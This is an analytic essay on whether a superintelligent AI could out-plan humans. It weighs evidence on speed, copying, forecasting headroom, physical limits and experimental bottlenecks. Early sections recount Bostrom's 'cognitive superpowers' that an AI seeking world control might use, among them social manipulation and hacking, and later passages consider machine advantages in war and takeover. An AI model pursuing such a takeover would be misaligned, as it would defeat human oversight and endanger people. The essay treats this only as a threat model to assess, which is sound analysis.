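# Could a Superintelligent AI Out-Plan Humans? The Evidence on Strategy, Prediction and Pattern Recognition

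## What it would mean to out-plan people

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain of thought. Nobody has built one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected the machine to design a better one. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes the passage in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his 2015 Scientific American review of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book. Whether such a system could beat people at strategy depends on what counts as strategy, how much better than people anything could be at it, and which people it has to beat.

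Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* starts from Bostrom's definition, which covers "virtually all" domains of interest. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, requires a system to surpass humans substantially in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, go further and allow arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by the laws of physics. This last definition is useful because anything such a system could not do would also be impossible for a weaker one.

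*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that they find superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. That objection applies most to claims about intelligence in general. It doesn't apply to claims that a system wins more often at a particular task, and most of the evidence takes that form.

### Bostrom's three forms, and one superpower

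Bostrom distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. In Koch's example, it gets from first thoughts about space and time to general relativity within an hour, which took Einstein a decade. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing mind or organisation. Koch's example is a team of Einsteins. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and qualitatively far smarter. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals, which never reach human abilities however intensively people train them.

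The differences between the three forms of superintelligence matter for planning. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Extra minds help when a job can be split into parts, though they have to spend effort keeping each other informed. They help less with a plan in which each step depends on the one before. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two and so gain their abilities, but this might happen too late to help in a war or a takeover attempt.

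Bostrom also listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is strategizing, the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. The others are intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine that could beat every general and chief executive individually might therefore still not meet his definition.

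The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had traced human dominance to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Perhaps a supercomputer would be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no ability to dominate. The history of brains is therefore a poor guide to how much advantage better planning brings, though it may still bring some.

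### Recognising, predicting and choosing

A fire lieutenant took his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire, but the water had little effect. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and oddly quiet for so much heat. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

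Sotala takes the case from the psychologist Gary Klein. It is a good example of pattern recognition, in which a person matches the present situation, often unconsciously, against many remembered ones. The lieutenant noticed that this fire was unlike the others, but he did not foresee the collapse. When nothing familiar fits, experts use what Klein calls mental simulation, working through how the situation could have arisen and what each possible action would do. This is slower than pattern recognition and much closer to planning.

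Prediction means assigning probabilities to events, and other people can score it objectively, but the scoring rule must be chosen carefully if it is to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 80% likely, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports 80%, she can expect to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but if she reports 100%, she can expect 0.8. If her score is instead the logarithm of that probability, reporting 100% gives her a one-in-five chance of scoring the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Her best policy is then to report what she believes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concludes from this that two minds starting from the same information will tend towards the same predictions as both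 improve, since there is only one reality to check them against.

Strategy means choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal against opponents who respond. Yudkowsky and Soares use the broader word "steering", which also covers planning without an opponent, and they stress that two excellent steerers may pursue opposite goals, as opposing generals do. Their standard example is the chess program Stockfish. They explain in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that a person playing Stockfish cannot predict its moves, because that would take equal skill at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. Strategy also differs from ordinary forecasting because opponents respond. A rival firm may well change course once it sees a competitor's plan, whereas a forecast does not change a storm's path.

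These abilities come apart in practice. Traders, taken together, predict short-term share prices far better than any individual does, and yet a share price steers nothing. Stockfish steers a chessboard superbly and cannot forecast an election. The abilities also lean on one another: a physicist has to plan experiments in order to predict well, and a general has to predict the enemy in order to plan well. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what strategy in the real world usually takes:

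- accurate models of individuals and groups
- persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
- the ability to plan and gather resources over years, and to change the plan as things change

The last item involves a long planning horizon, meaning that the plan or forecast reaches far into the future, whereas a chess game is over in hours. So a superhuman result in one of these abilities is some evidence about the others, but it may not be much.

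### Headroom

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson give two opposite reasons why it can be small. Some tasks are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Two careful adults always draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence playing either of them would also draw. Other tasks are so hard that nobody can do them well. No one can say today whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon next year, because the atmosphere is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. A superintelligence could do no better than give the average for the season, as people do now.

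Poor human performance at a task doesn't show whether a machine could do much better. Sotala reproduces a list that the psychologist James Shanteau drew up in 1992 of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors do well, while intelligence analysts, stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists do badly. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. If poor feedback is the only reason analysts do badly, a machine that could learn from far more cases might do much better than they do, but if the events themselves are close to unpredictable, it would do hardly any better. This uncertainty matters here because intelligence analysis has much more to do with strategy than grain inspection does.

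Sotala thinks the limits to prediction are real, but that nothing about them implies people are close to reaching them. That seems logically right, but the size of the gap has to be measured task by task. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) shows how much the task matters. Sports are hard to predict by design, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Alexander measures forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. In data on sports, good forecasts beat a flat guess of 50% by about 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most of the questions in the comparison concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat it by 0.13.

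Irreducible error is the part of a prediction's error that no method can remove, given the information available. Nobody knows how large it is for world events. Alexander estimated it roughly, by analogy with earlier advances in forecasting and chess. He considered an event that will in fact happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%, and estimated that the best possible AI would on average give it a probability between 54% and 62%. He calls this "napkin math", and other analogies would give other numbers, but a rough estimate is still more useful than an argument about whether perfect forecasting is possible.

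A small advantage can also decide a contest. Alexander points out that if the best people play at 99% of perfection and a machine at 99.9%, the machine might still win every game. A forecaster with the same advantage would be right only slightly more often. A long run of victories therefore shows who is better, but is weak evidence of how far the loser was from perfect play.

### What unlimited prediction would require

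The idea that headroom might be vast everywhere owes something to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, he imagined an intellect for which nothing would be uncertain and the future would be as plain as the past. It would have to know all the forces at work in nature and where everything was at one instant, and be able to analyze all of this.

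Only the capacity for analysis is intelligence in the ordinary sense. Knowledge of the forces comes from experiment and theory, and knowledge of the positions comes from measurement, which no amount of thought can replace. Laplace's favourite success, the prediction of the return of Halley's comet, drew on all three. Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one astronomers had recorded in 1531 and 1607, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759, which was right to within a few weeks. Clairaut only had to calculate, because he had one comet to follow, a known law of gravity and a long run of observations.

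Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance. He thought human choices were equally determined, since the will never acts without a motive. But he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he imagined. A superintelligence with ordinary instruments would also lack data, though less severely than we do. And while Laplace's intellect only observes, a strategist has to act, and other people respond. Even so, a planner with slightly better foresight than its rivals could still beat them.

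### Which people?

One person working alone is the simplest opponent to test, though institutions are often stronger. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but If Anyone Builds It points out that he out-predicted the market on one company among a huge number, and that practically nobody does so on most shares. An AI that picked shares better than any individual could still lose money to the market as a whole.

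Institutions can be slow, and their committees don't reliably correct their members' mistakes. *Superintelligence 5* observes that when someone steals chewing gum from a Target store in the US, an employee can react at once, but any cleverness the company itself contributes is in procedures that may have taken months or years to set up. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), drawing on earlier management research, notes that organisational processes often amplify individual biases. A board of directors may therefore sometimes be easier to out-plan than its ablest member. The paper also lists more information, more computing capacity and greater consistency as reasons why AI might escape the limits on human judgment.

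Some researchers expect aided humans, meaning people who use AI tools, to keep pace with AI indefinitely. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets its threshold at the best groups of humans. A reader objected in the comments that such groups will have AI too, so the threshold would rise along with the technology and perhaps no system would ever cross it, however powerful. The author accepted a moving threshold, since people's strategic capacity changes anyway (crowdfunding was once a new way to coordinate), but did not have much hope that AI tools would keep people ahead, because an AI could adopt many of the same aids.

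Another commenter asked about money, since an agent on a laptop with a tiny budget will achieve little, however well it reasons. The author replied that strategic action, as the post defines it, includes the resources to act. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but a test of planning ability is cleaner if both sides have the same resources, as in chess, so that a win reflects the planning.

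### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments from hardware and mathematics can show that an advantage is possible, or that it is impossible for any intelligence, but they seldom show how large it would be in practice. Games test programs against the best human players under equal conditions and give results that are hard to dispute, but they have fixed rules, unlike business and war. Forecasting tournaments use real events, but forecasters only have to predict them, not act on them. Simulated companies and conflicts require a series of decisions, but how useful their results are depends on how realistic the simulation is. Records of human leaders give some idea of how much a better strategist changes outcomes. Studies of people who work with AI come closest to testing the opponent a superintelligence would probably face, but they are limited to the AI available at the time.

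## Why speed, copying and memory might make a better strategist

The strongest case for a machine strategist starts with hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast. Both comparisons come from a list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. The research group AI Impacts includes the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

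Slow neurons limit how many steps a brain can do in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second involves not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Brains make up for this by having billions of neurons work at once, which suits recognising a face but not a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Planning several moves ahead is partly a calculation of that kind, so a mind that was fast at both parallel and sequential work would have an advantage.

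### Twenty-seven years in a day

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares use the hardware comparison to estimate how fast a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while by their figures the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If a computer needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of a single neural spike, it would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They consider a thousand a generous allowance, but they admit that nobody knows how much computation goes into whether a neuron fires. The estimate is of the speed that hardware would permit once someone had found the right computations to run on it.

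At that speed, a machine could do 10,000 days of thinking, or about 27 years' worth, in one day. If negotiators adjourned for an hour, it would have nearly 14 months to consider its next offer. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagined a mind this fast reading a book in a few seconds and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. He also imagined it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a little too long for a one-metre fall, which takes 0.45 seconds and would seem to last an hour and a quarter.

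### Why clock speed is not speed of thought

No existing AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people, even though AI chips run at the speeds Bostrom gives. The AI researcher Ege Erdil explains why in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a long series of matrix multiplications, and each multiplication needs the result of the one before.

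Erdil works out the time per token from the A100, an Nvidia chip with a top clock speed of 1.41 GHz. Much of the delay comes from moving data, since even the nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles to reach. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds. A large model has perhaps 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, so a token takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, and the model can produce about 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds, but the model produces only one token in the time a neuron firing at its maximum rate fires four times, so the hardware's ten-million-fold advantage has almost disappeared.

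One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, replied that the delay is largely due to cost. A chip with a separate circuit for each of a model's 175 billion connections could run perhaps a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Erdil doubted this, partly because signals would take too long to cross anything that large. So the 10,000-fold figure may be possible, but it is a poor guide to the machines anyone is likely to build soon.

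Measured output speeds have risen since Erdil wrote. In June 2026, MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) ranked 87 models. Inception's Mercury 2 came first at 1,075 tokens a second, the next fastest produced 358, and several well-known models produced about 200. Erdil counts 50 tokens as roughly 20 words, so 200 tokens a second would be about 80 words a second, and 1,075 would be about 430. A person typing quickly produces one word a second. But people think faster than they type, and a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once.

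Time to finish a whole task is a better measure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared AI agents with human workers on the same tasks in a range of occupations. On tasks where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about eight and a half times as fast. Counting only those tasks prevents agents that gave up early from looking fast, but it also leaves out any work the agents couldn't do.

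Better thinking also takes models longer. In late 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* found that the quickest model took 0.6 minutes per task. The four quickest models were all running at their "low" setting, while the four that scored highest for intelligence were all running at "high" or above. Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute, led by Evelina Fedorenko, reported in 2025 that the kinds of problem that need the most processing from reasoning models are also the ones people take longest to solve. A machine might therefore keep its speed advantage on harder problems, provided it can solve them, though the finding doesn't show how large that advantage would be.

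| Speed compared with a person | Thought in one day | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 times | 8.5 days | Agents and workers on shared tasks, 2025 |
| 100 times | About 3 months | A commenter's upper guess for future AI |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | Yudkowsky and Soares's hardware estimate |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,700 years | Bostrom's extreme case |

Another reader of Erdil's post made the guess of 100 times. This reader expects AI eventually to do everything a good start-up founder does, from reading up on tax law to redesigning the product, 10 to 100 times faster, except when it has to wait for other people. Even the lower figure would matter in a crisis, because one side could do ten days' worth of thinking in a single day.

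### Copies, shared memory and attention

Erdil's limit applies only to a single line of thought. In the same 20 milliseconds, a chip can work on many other requests, and more chips can run more copies. Current hardware is therefore better suited to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence than to speed superintelligence.

Copying is the main reason a machine collective could outdo a human one. A human strategist takes decades to raise and train, while a copied program starts with everything the original had learned. AI Impacts' excerpt also describes a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs whose shared goal would avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human organisations. Copies could also share memories. Bostrom imagines a billion of them synchronising their databases so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. In a war, separate copies could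 study each enemy commander, port and supply line, and all of them would soon know what the others had found, without the briefings and reports a human staff needs. Such sharing requires the copies to store what they know in a standard format, which Bostrom didn't expect the first simulations of human brains to do.

More minds may still bring disappointing returns. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader counted significant advances in science and technology from four published lists and found that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, so total output had hardly changed. The reader blamed organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what other scientists publish. Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy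 discoveries. Copies with shared memories would largely avoid the problem of keeping up with each other's work, but the remaining discoveries would be just as hard. The counts are rough, and I wouldn't expect strategy to behave exactly like science, but they are evidence against assuming that a thousand copies would plan a thousand times better.

Tireless attention fits the speed form best, because it adds hours of thought. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 hours a year. A machine that never stops works 8,760, about four and a half times as many, and its performance doesn't decline with fatigue.

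A larger working memory would be a form of quality superintelligence. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once. Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room might directly grasp relationships that people have to work out laboriously. He also points out that seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, and that an AI could have similar machinery for business strategy.

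### How far a machine could improve on an expert

A machine with better hardware would not necessarily choose better actions. Sotala uses research on human experts to examine whether it would. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions will best serve one's goals. Experts do this through pattern recognition and mental simulation, as the fire lieutenant did, so Sotala asks how far a machine could improve each.

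The answer depends first on whether the field has patterns to learn. Sotala relies on a 2009 paper by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the available cues have a stable relationship to later events and the expert has had enough practice with good feedback. By this standard, they rated long-term political forecasting close to zero. They rated warfare higher because, although it is very uncertain, like poker, the best moves in both reliably improve the chance of success. A better strategist could therefore have an advantage even if nobody can foresee how a war will end.

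Mental simulation looks like the easier of the two to improve. According to Klein, people's simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps. Using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, one professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts could name only two causes and didn't simulate anything. The professor's main error was to expect the government to close unproductive plants as ruthlessly as it had promised. Sotala observes that the next model could include the government's caution as a fourth cause. Computer models already handle tens of thousands of variables, although combining very different kinds of model in one simulation is harder.

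A small increase in the number of factors considered might be enough to improve forecasts. Sotala cites superforecasters, people who have proved to be among the most accurate forecasters of world events. In one large tournament, they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. This evidence is suggestive at best, because superforecasters may have differed from the other participants in many other ways.

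A machine could also pursue several lines of enquiry at once. One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to forecast whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after several years. Then he considered how it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, a Palestinian enemy might have done it, or someone might have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Flack had to consider these possibilities one by one while keeping the main question in mind. A machine could run a separate process for each possibility and use another to combine the results.

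Human teams get part of this benefit. In the tournament's first year, they beat individuals with similar training by 0.025 to 0.05 on the Brier score (Sotala's figures are twice as large because they use a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2). Team members had to read much of the same material separately and tell each other about it in writing, which processes that share a memory would not need to do.

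A machine might become better than people at recognizing patterns by learning more from the same experience. Chess students improve fastest by guessing a grandmaster's move, comparing it with the real one and working out what they missed. People can keep this up only for short periods. A machine with enough computing power could learn this way from everything it observed. It could also check many of its guesses about people against online records of how they behave, without running its own experiments.

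Sotala sees no reason why the returns to intelligence should run out at the human level. The birth canal and the brain's energy use help limit brain size, and both are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Returns also seem to continue to the top of the human range. In a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people, 3% of those in the top quarter of the top 1% later got tenure at one of the country's fifty best universities, compared with 0.4% of those in the bottom quarter. This is only a correlation, and it isn't evidence about what happens beyond the human range.

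The argument is weakest on working memory, which Klein suspects limits the size of human simulations. Sotala concedes that human working memory is unlike a computer's memory, and that people with more of it may just be better at ignoring what is irrelevant. If so, larger simulations would require better algorithms, not more memory chips. He concludes that no AI could prepare a single plan covering every possibility, but that an AI could revise its plans faster and better than its human opponents, as a strong chess player does against a novice.

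### Whether one advantage is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that a machine may not need all these advantages, and that being far better in one or two respects might be decisive. Human groups have often come to dominate others through fairly small leads in science, technology or planning, they argue, and small leads can compound. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. A side that wins 55% of its encounters has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101. But that assumes many independent, equally important encounters. Two or three decisions may decide a war, and then a side with an advantage of this size would often lose.

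Speed is the clearest advantage machines have, but a faster mind of the same quality may only make the same mistakes sooner. A reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that a fast military AI that can't understand a cleverer opponent's trick will fail to understand it "again and again, very fast". Sotala similarly notes that people can practise for years without improving if they get no feedback on their mistakes.

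Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, is an example. Another of Erdil's readers argued that before computers overtook people, extra time for both sides favoured the human. People examined a few promising lines in depth, while programs spread their effort over a number of positions that grew exponentially with every move ahead. Erdil replied that an ordinary computer of 1997 could still have matched the best players if it alone had been given far more time. Both claims can be right, because extra time improves play but helps much less when the method is poor.

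The objection is weaker against a mind that can find its own errors. A fast thinker can return to a problem, try a different approach and compare the results, so some of its extra speed improves the quality of its thinking. This works well in mathematics, where it can check a proof by reasoning alone. But a general's plan usually depends on facts that reasoning can't supply, such as whether an ally will keep a promise. With twenty-seven years of thought, the machine might produce an excellent plan for either case, but it would still have to wait to find out which plan it needed.

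## Physical limits and the time the outside world takes

A machine that could do decades of thinking between messages would still have to run on hardware and wait for replies. Physics restricts the hardware, but today's computers are so far from the strictest limits that we can infer little from them about what a superintelligence could do. Waiting is a more immediate problem, and people who have thought about it disagree on how much of it a better thinker could avoid.

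### How far computers are from the limits of physics

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary arithmetic must give off this heat too, because a chip that takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer discards eight bits. Most physicists accept the bound, and in 2016 researchers who flipped a tiny magnet from one state to the other measured only 44% more heat than the minimum.

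According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), switching a logic gate in a microprocessor takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, over 30,000 times Landauer's bound. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, more than a billion times the bound.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used the bound to estimate how much room for improvement is left. It measured that room in "effective compute", which treats halving the computation a program needs as equivalent to doubling the hardware.

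| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹² times |
| Better chips | About 200 times with the present kind of chip, or a few million times near Landauer's bound |
| More chips | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth, or 10¹⁴ times with all the sun's output |

The chip estimate follows almost directly from Landauer's bound, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Forethought assumes ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for current chips. The software estimate is much less certain. It starts from a guess that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations and that training a model called GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, which would make people 100,000 times more efficient at learning. Forethought then adds a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰,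 because brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners, and takes the middle of the range. Forethought itself describes the whole analysis as a rough research note.

Still, the gap is so large that big errors would hardly matter. At today's efficiency, 10²⁴ operations use about 28,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At Landauer's bound they would use 33,000 joules, enough to boil about 100 millilitres of water. A real machine couldn't quite reach the bound, because it would have to erase bits infinitely slowly, and faster erasure takes more energy. But the bound applies only to operations that lose information. Engineers might one day build reversible computers, which avoid losing information and so could use even less energy.

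How much any of this improves plans is unknown. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists the speed of light and Landauer's bound among the limits on any superintelligence, along with the time that experiments and construction take. It adds that the list doesn't settle whether such a system could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate of 1750.

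The speed of light would limit a fast thinker more than the cost of energy. A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. To a mind running at a million times human speed, Bostrom's extreme case, that delay would feel like nearly 28 hours, and the reply to a question would take more than two days. A signal could pass between its parts in what felt like a second only if they were within about 200 metres of each other. So a mind that fast could fill a building, but copies of it on different continents would have to act on their own judgment, much as colonial governors did when letters took months. At 10,000 times human speed, the one-way delay would feel like a tolerable 17 minutes.

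### When thinking is only part of the job

Most of the delays a strategist faces are far longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project, and a machine does the thinking s times as fast. The thinking now takes p/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − p, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 10% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought would shorten the project by only a tenth. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

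| Share of the project spent thinking | Overall speedup if thought is 10 times as fast | Overall speedup if thought is 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |

The results depend almost entirely on p, which is mostly guesswork. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, by the aerospace engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025), supposes that AI could speed up perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace fleets, so even a perfect AI would make the industry progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

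*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats routine laboratory work, usually considered the slow part of science, as the part AI can accelerate. It puts this work at 90% of the total and insight at the remaining 10%, which limits the overall speedup to tenfold. But the paper suggests that AI would make the routine work only ten times faster. Science as a whole would then move 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take 19 years rather than 10. A superintelligence might instead be quick at insight and slow in the laboratory, which would make the limit much lower.

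Another weakness of the formula is that it holds the mix of work fixed. A team that could suddenly think much faster would do more thinking and run fewer experiments. In an online exchange about forecasts of AI research, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one side concedes that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for their slowness, but insists that the slowest step still limits the whole process. Both points seem right, but they leave open how much the slowest step can be shortened.

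The formula gives the time needed to finish a job, not how well the job is done. An army that needs a week to cross a river will take a week however fast its staff can think, but a staff working at 10,000 times human speed would have about 190 years of thinking time during the crossing. In a contest, the other side usually has to wait too, so a fast planner can benefit without finishing early by using the delay to prepare for whatever its opponent might do next. Each extra year of thinking would probably help less than the one before, though.

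### Waiting in AI research itself

AI research is a useful test of the argument because nearly all of it happens on computers. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much thinking in total. Their answers were only opinions about an imaginary company, but the main conclusion was that limited computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back, because finding better algorithms often requires running expensive trials.

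Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the most important slow process is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. Developers might get around this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to train with less computation. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such waiting would slow progress.

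The most extreme forecasts assume that cycles of AI improvement can keep getting shorter without limit. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that work as researchers and double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they manage the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that this can't happen if cycles have any minimum length, however much each one gains. He thinks it highly unlikely that cycles could shrink to almost no time.

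Progress could still be very fast. If no cycle in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, the first four doublings would take three years and nine months, and after that speeds would increase sixteenfold every year. By comparison, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues.

### Luuk's model of search by experiment

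Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, but a cleverer researcher might also waste fewer experiments. Hendrik Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, tries to measure that advantage in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He models discovery as a search through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. Intelligence is the probability β that a searcher picks the best productive hypothesis available. Otherwise the searcher picks at random, with a chance r of choosing a productive one. The overall chance of a productive pick is therefore β + (1 − β)r.

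Every test takes the same time, whoever chose it. The speed advantage of one searcher over another is then just the ratio of their chances:

M = (β_high + (1 − β_high)r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)r)

If two searchers have β of 0.9 and 0.1, and 10% of the hypotheses are productive, the better searcher makes a productive pick 91% of the time and the other 19%, so the better one is 4.8 times as fast. If only 1% are productive, those rates fall to 90.1% and 10.9%, and the advantage grows to 8.3 times. As productive hypotheses become rarer still, lucky picks become negligible and M approaches β_high/β_low, here 9. A perfect chooser, with β of 1, could never be more than ten times as fast as the weaker searcher.

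Luuk checked this with simulations of 100 real hypotheses. The value of each one depends on several others, and searchers can test some of them only after confirming others. Most versions also include decoys that never lead to an improvement. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two versions, ten hypotheses that open the way to many others also need authorisation, which makes their digital tests take 20 times as long and their physical tests five times as long. Luuk ran each version 100 times for each level of β and recorded the average time needed to find every available improvement.

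| Version | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Time at β = 1 | Speedup from β = 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no decoys | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three decoys per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine decoys | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine decoys | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
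| The same with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

If each physical test took a month, the searcher with β of 0.9 would finish in about ten months and the one with β of 0.1 in a little over seven years. In most conflicts, that difference would be a large advantage. But even the perfect chooser would need about nine months, because it must confirm about nine things one at a time.

Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a superintelligence to develop decisive new technology within days. Intelligence adds little when good ideas are common, because almost any searcher finds them. It adds a lot when they are rare, but mainly because the machine avoids the years that others waste. Adding three decoys for each real hypothesis raised the better searcher's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, even though that searcher got slightly slower.

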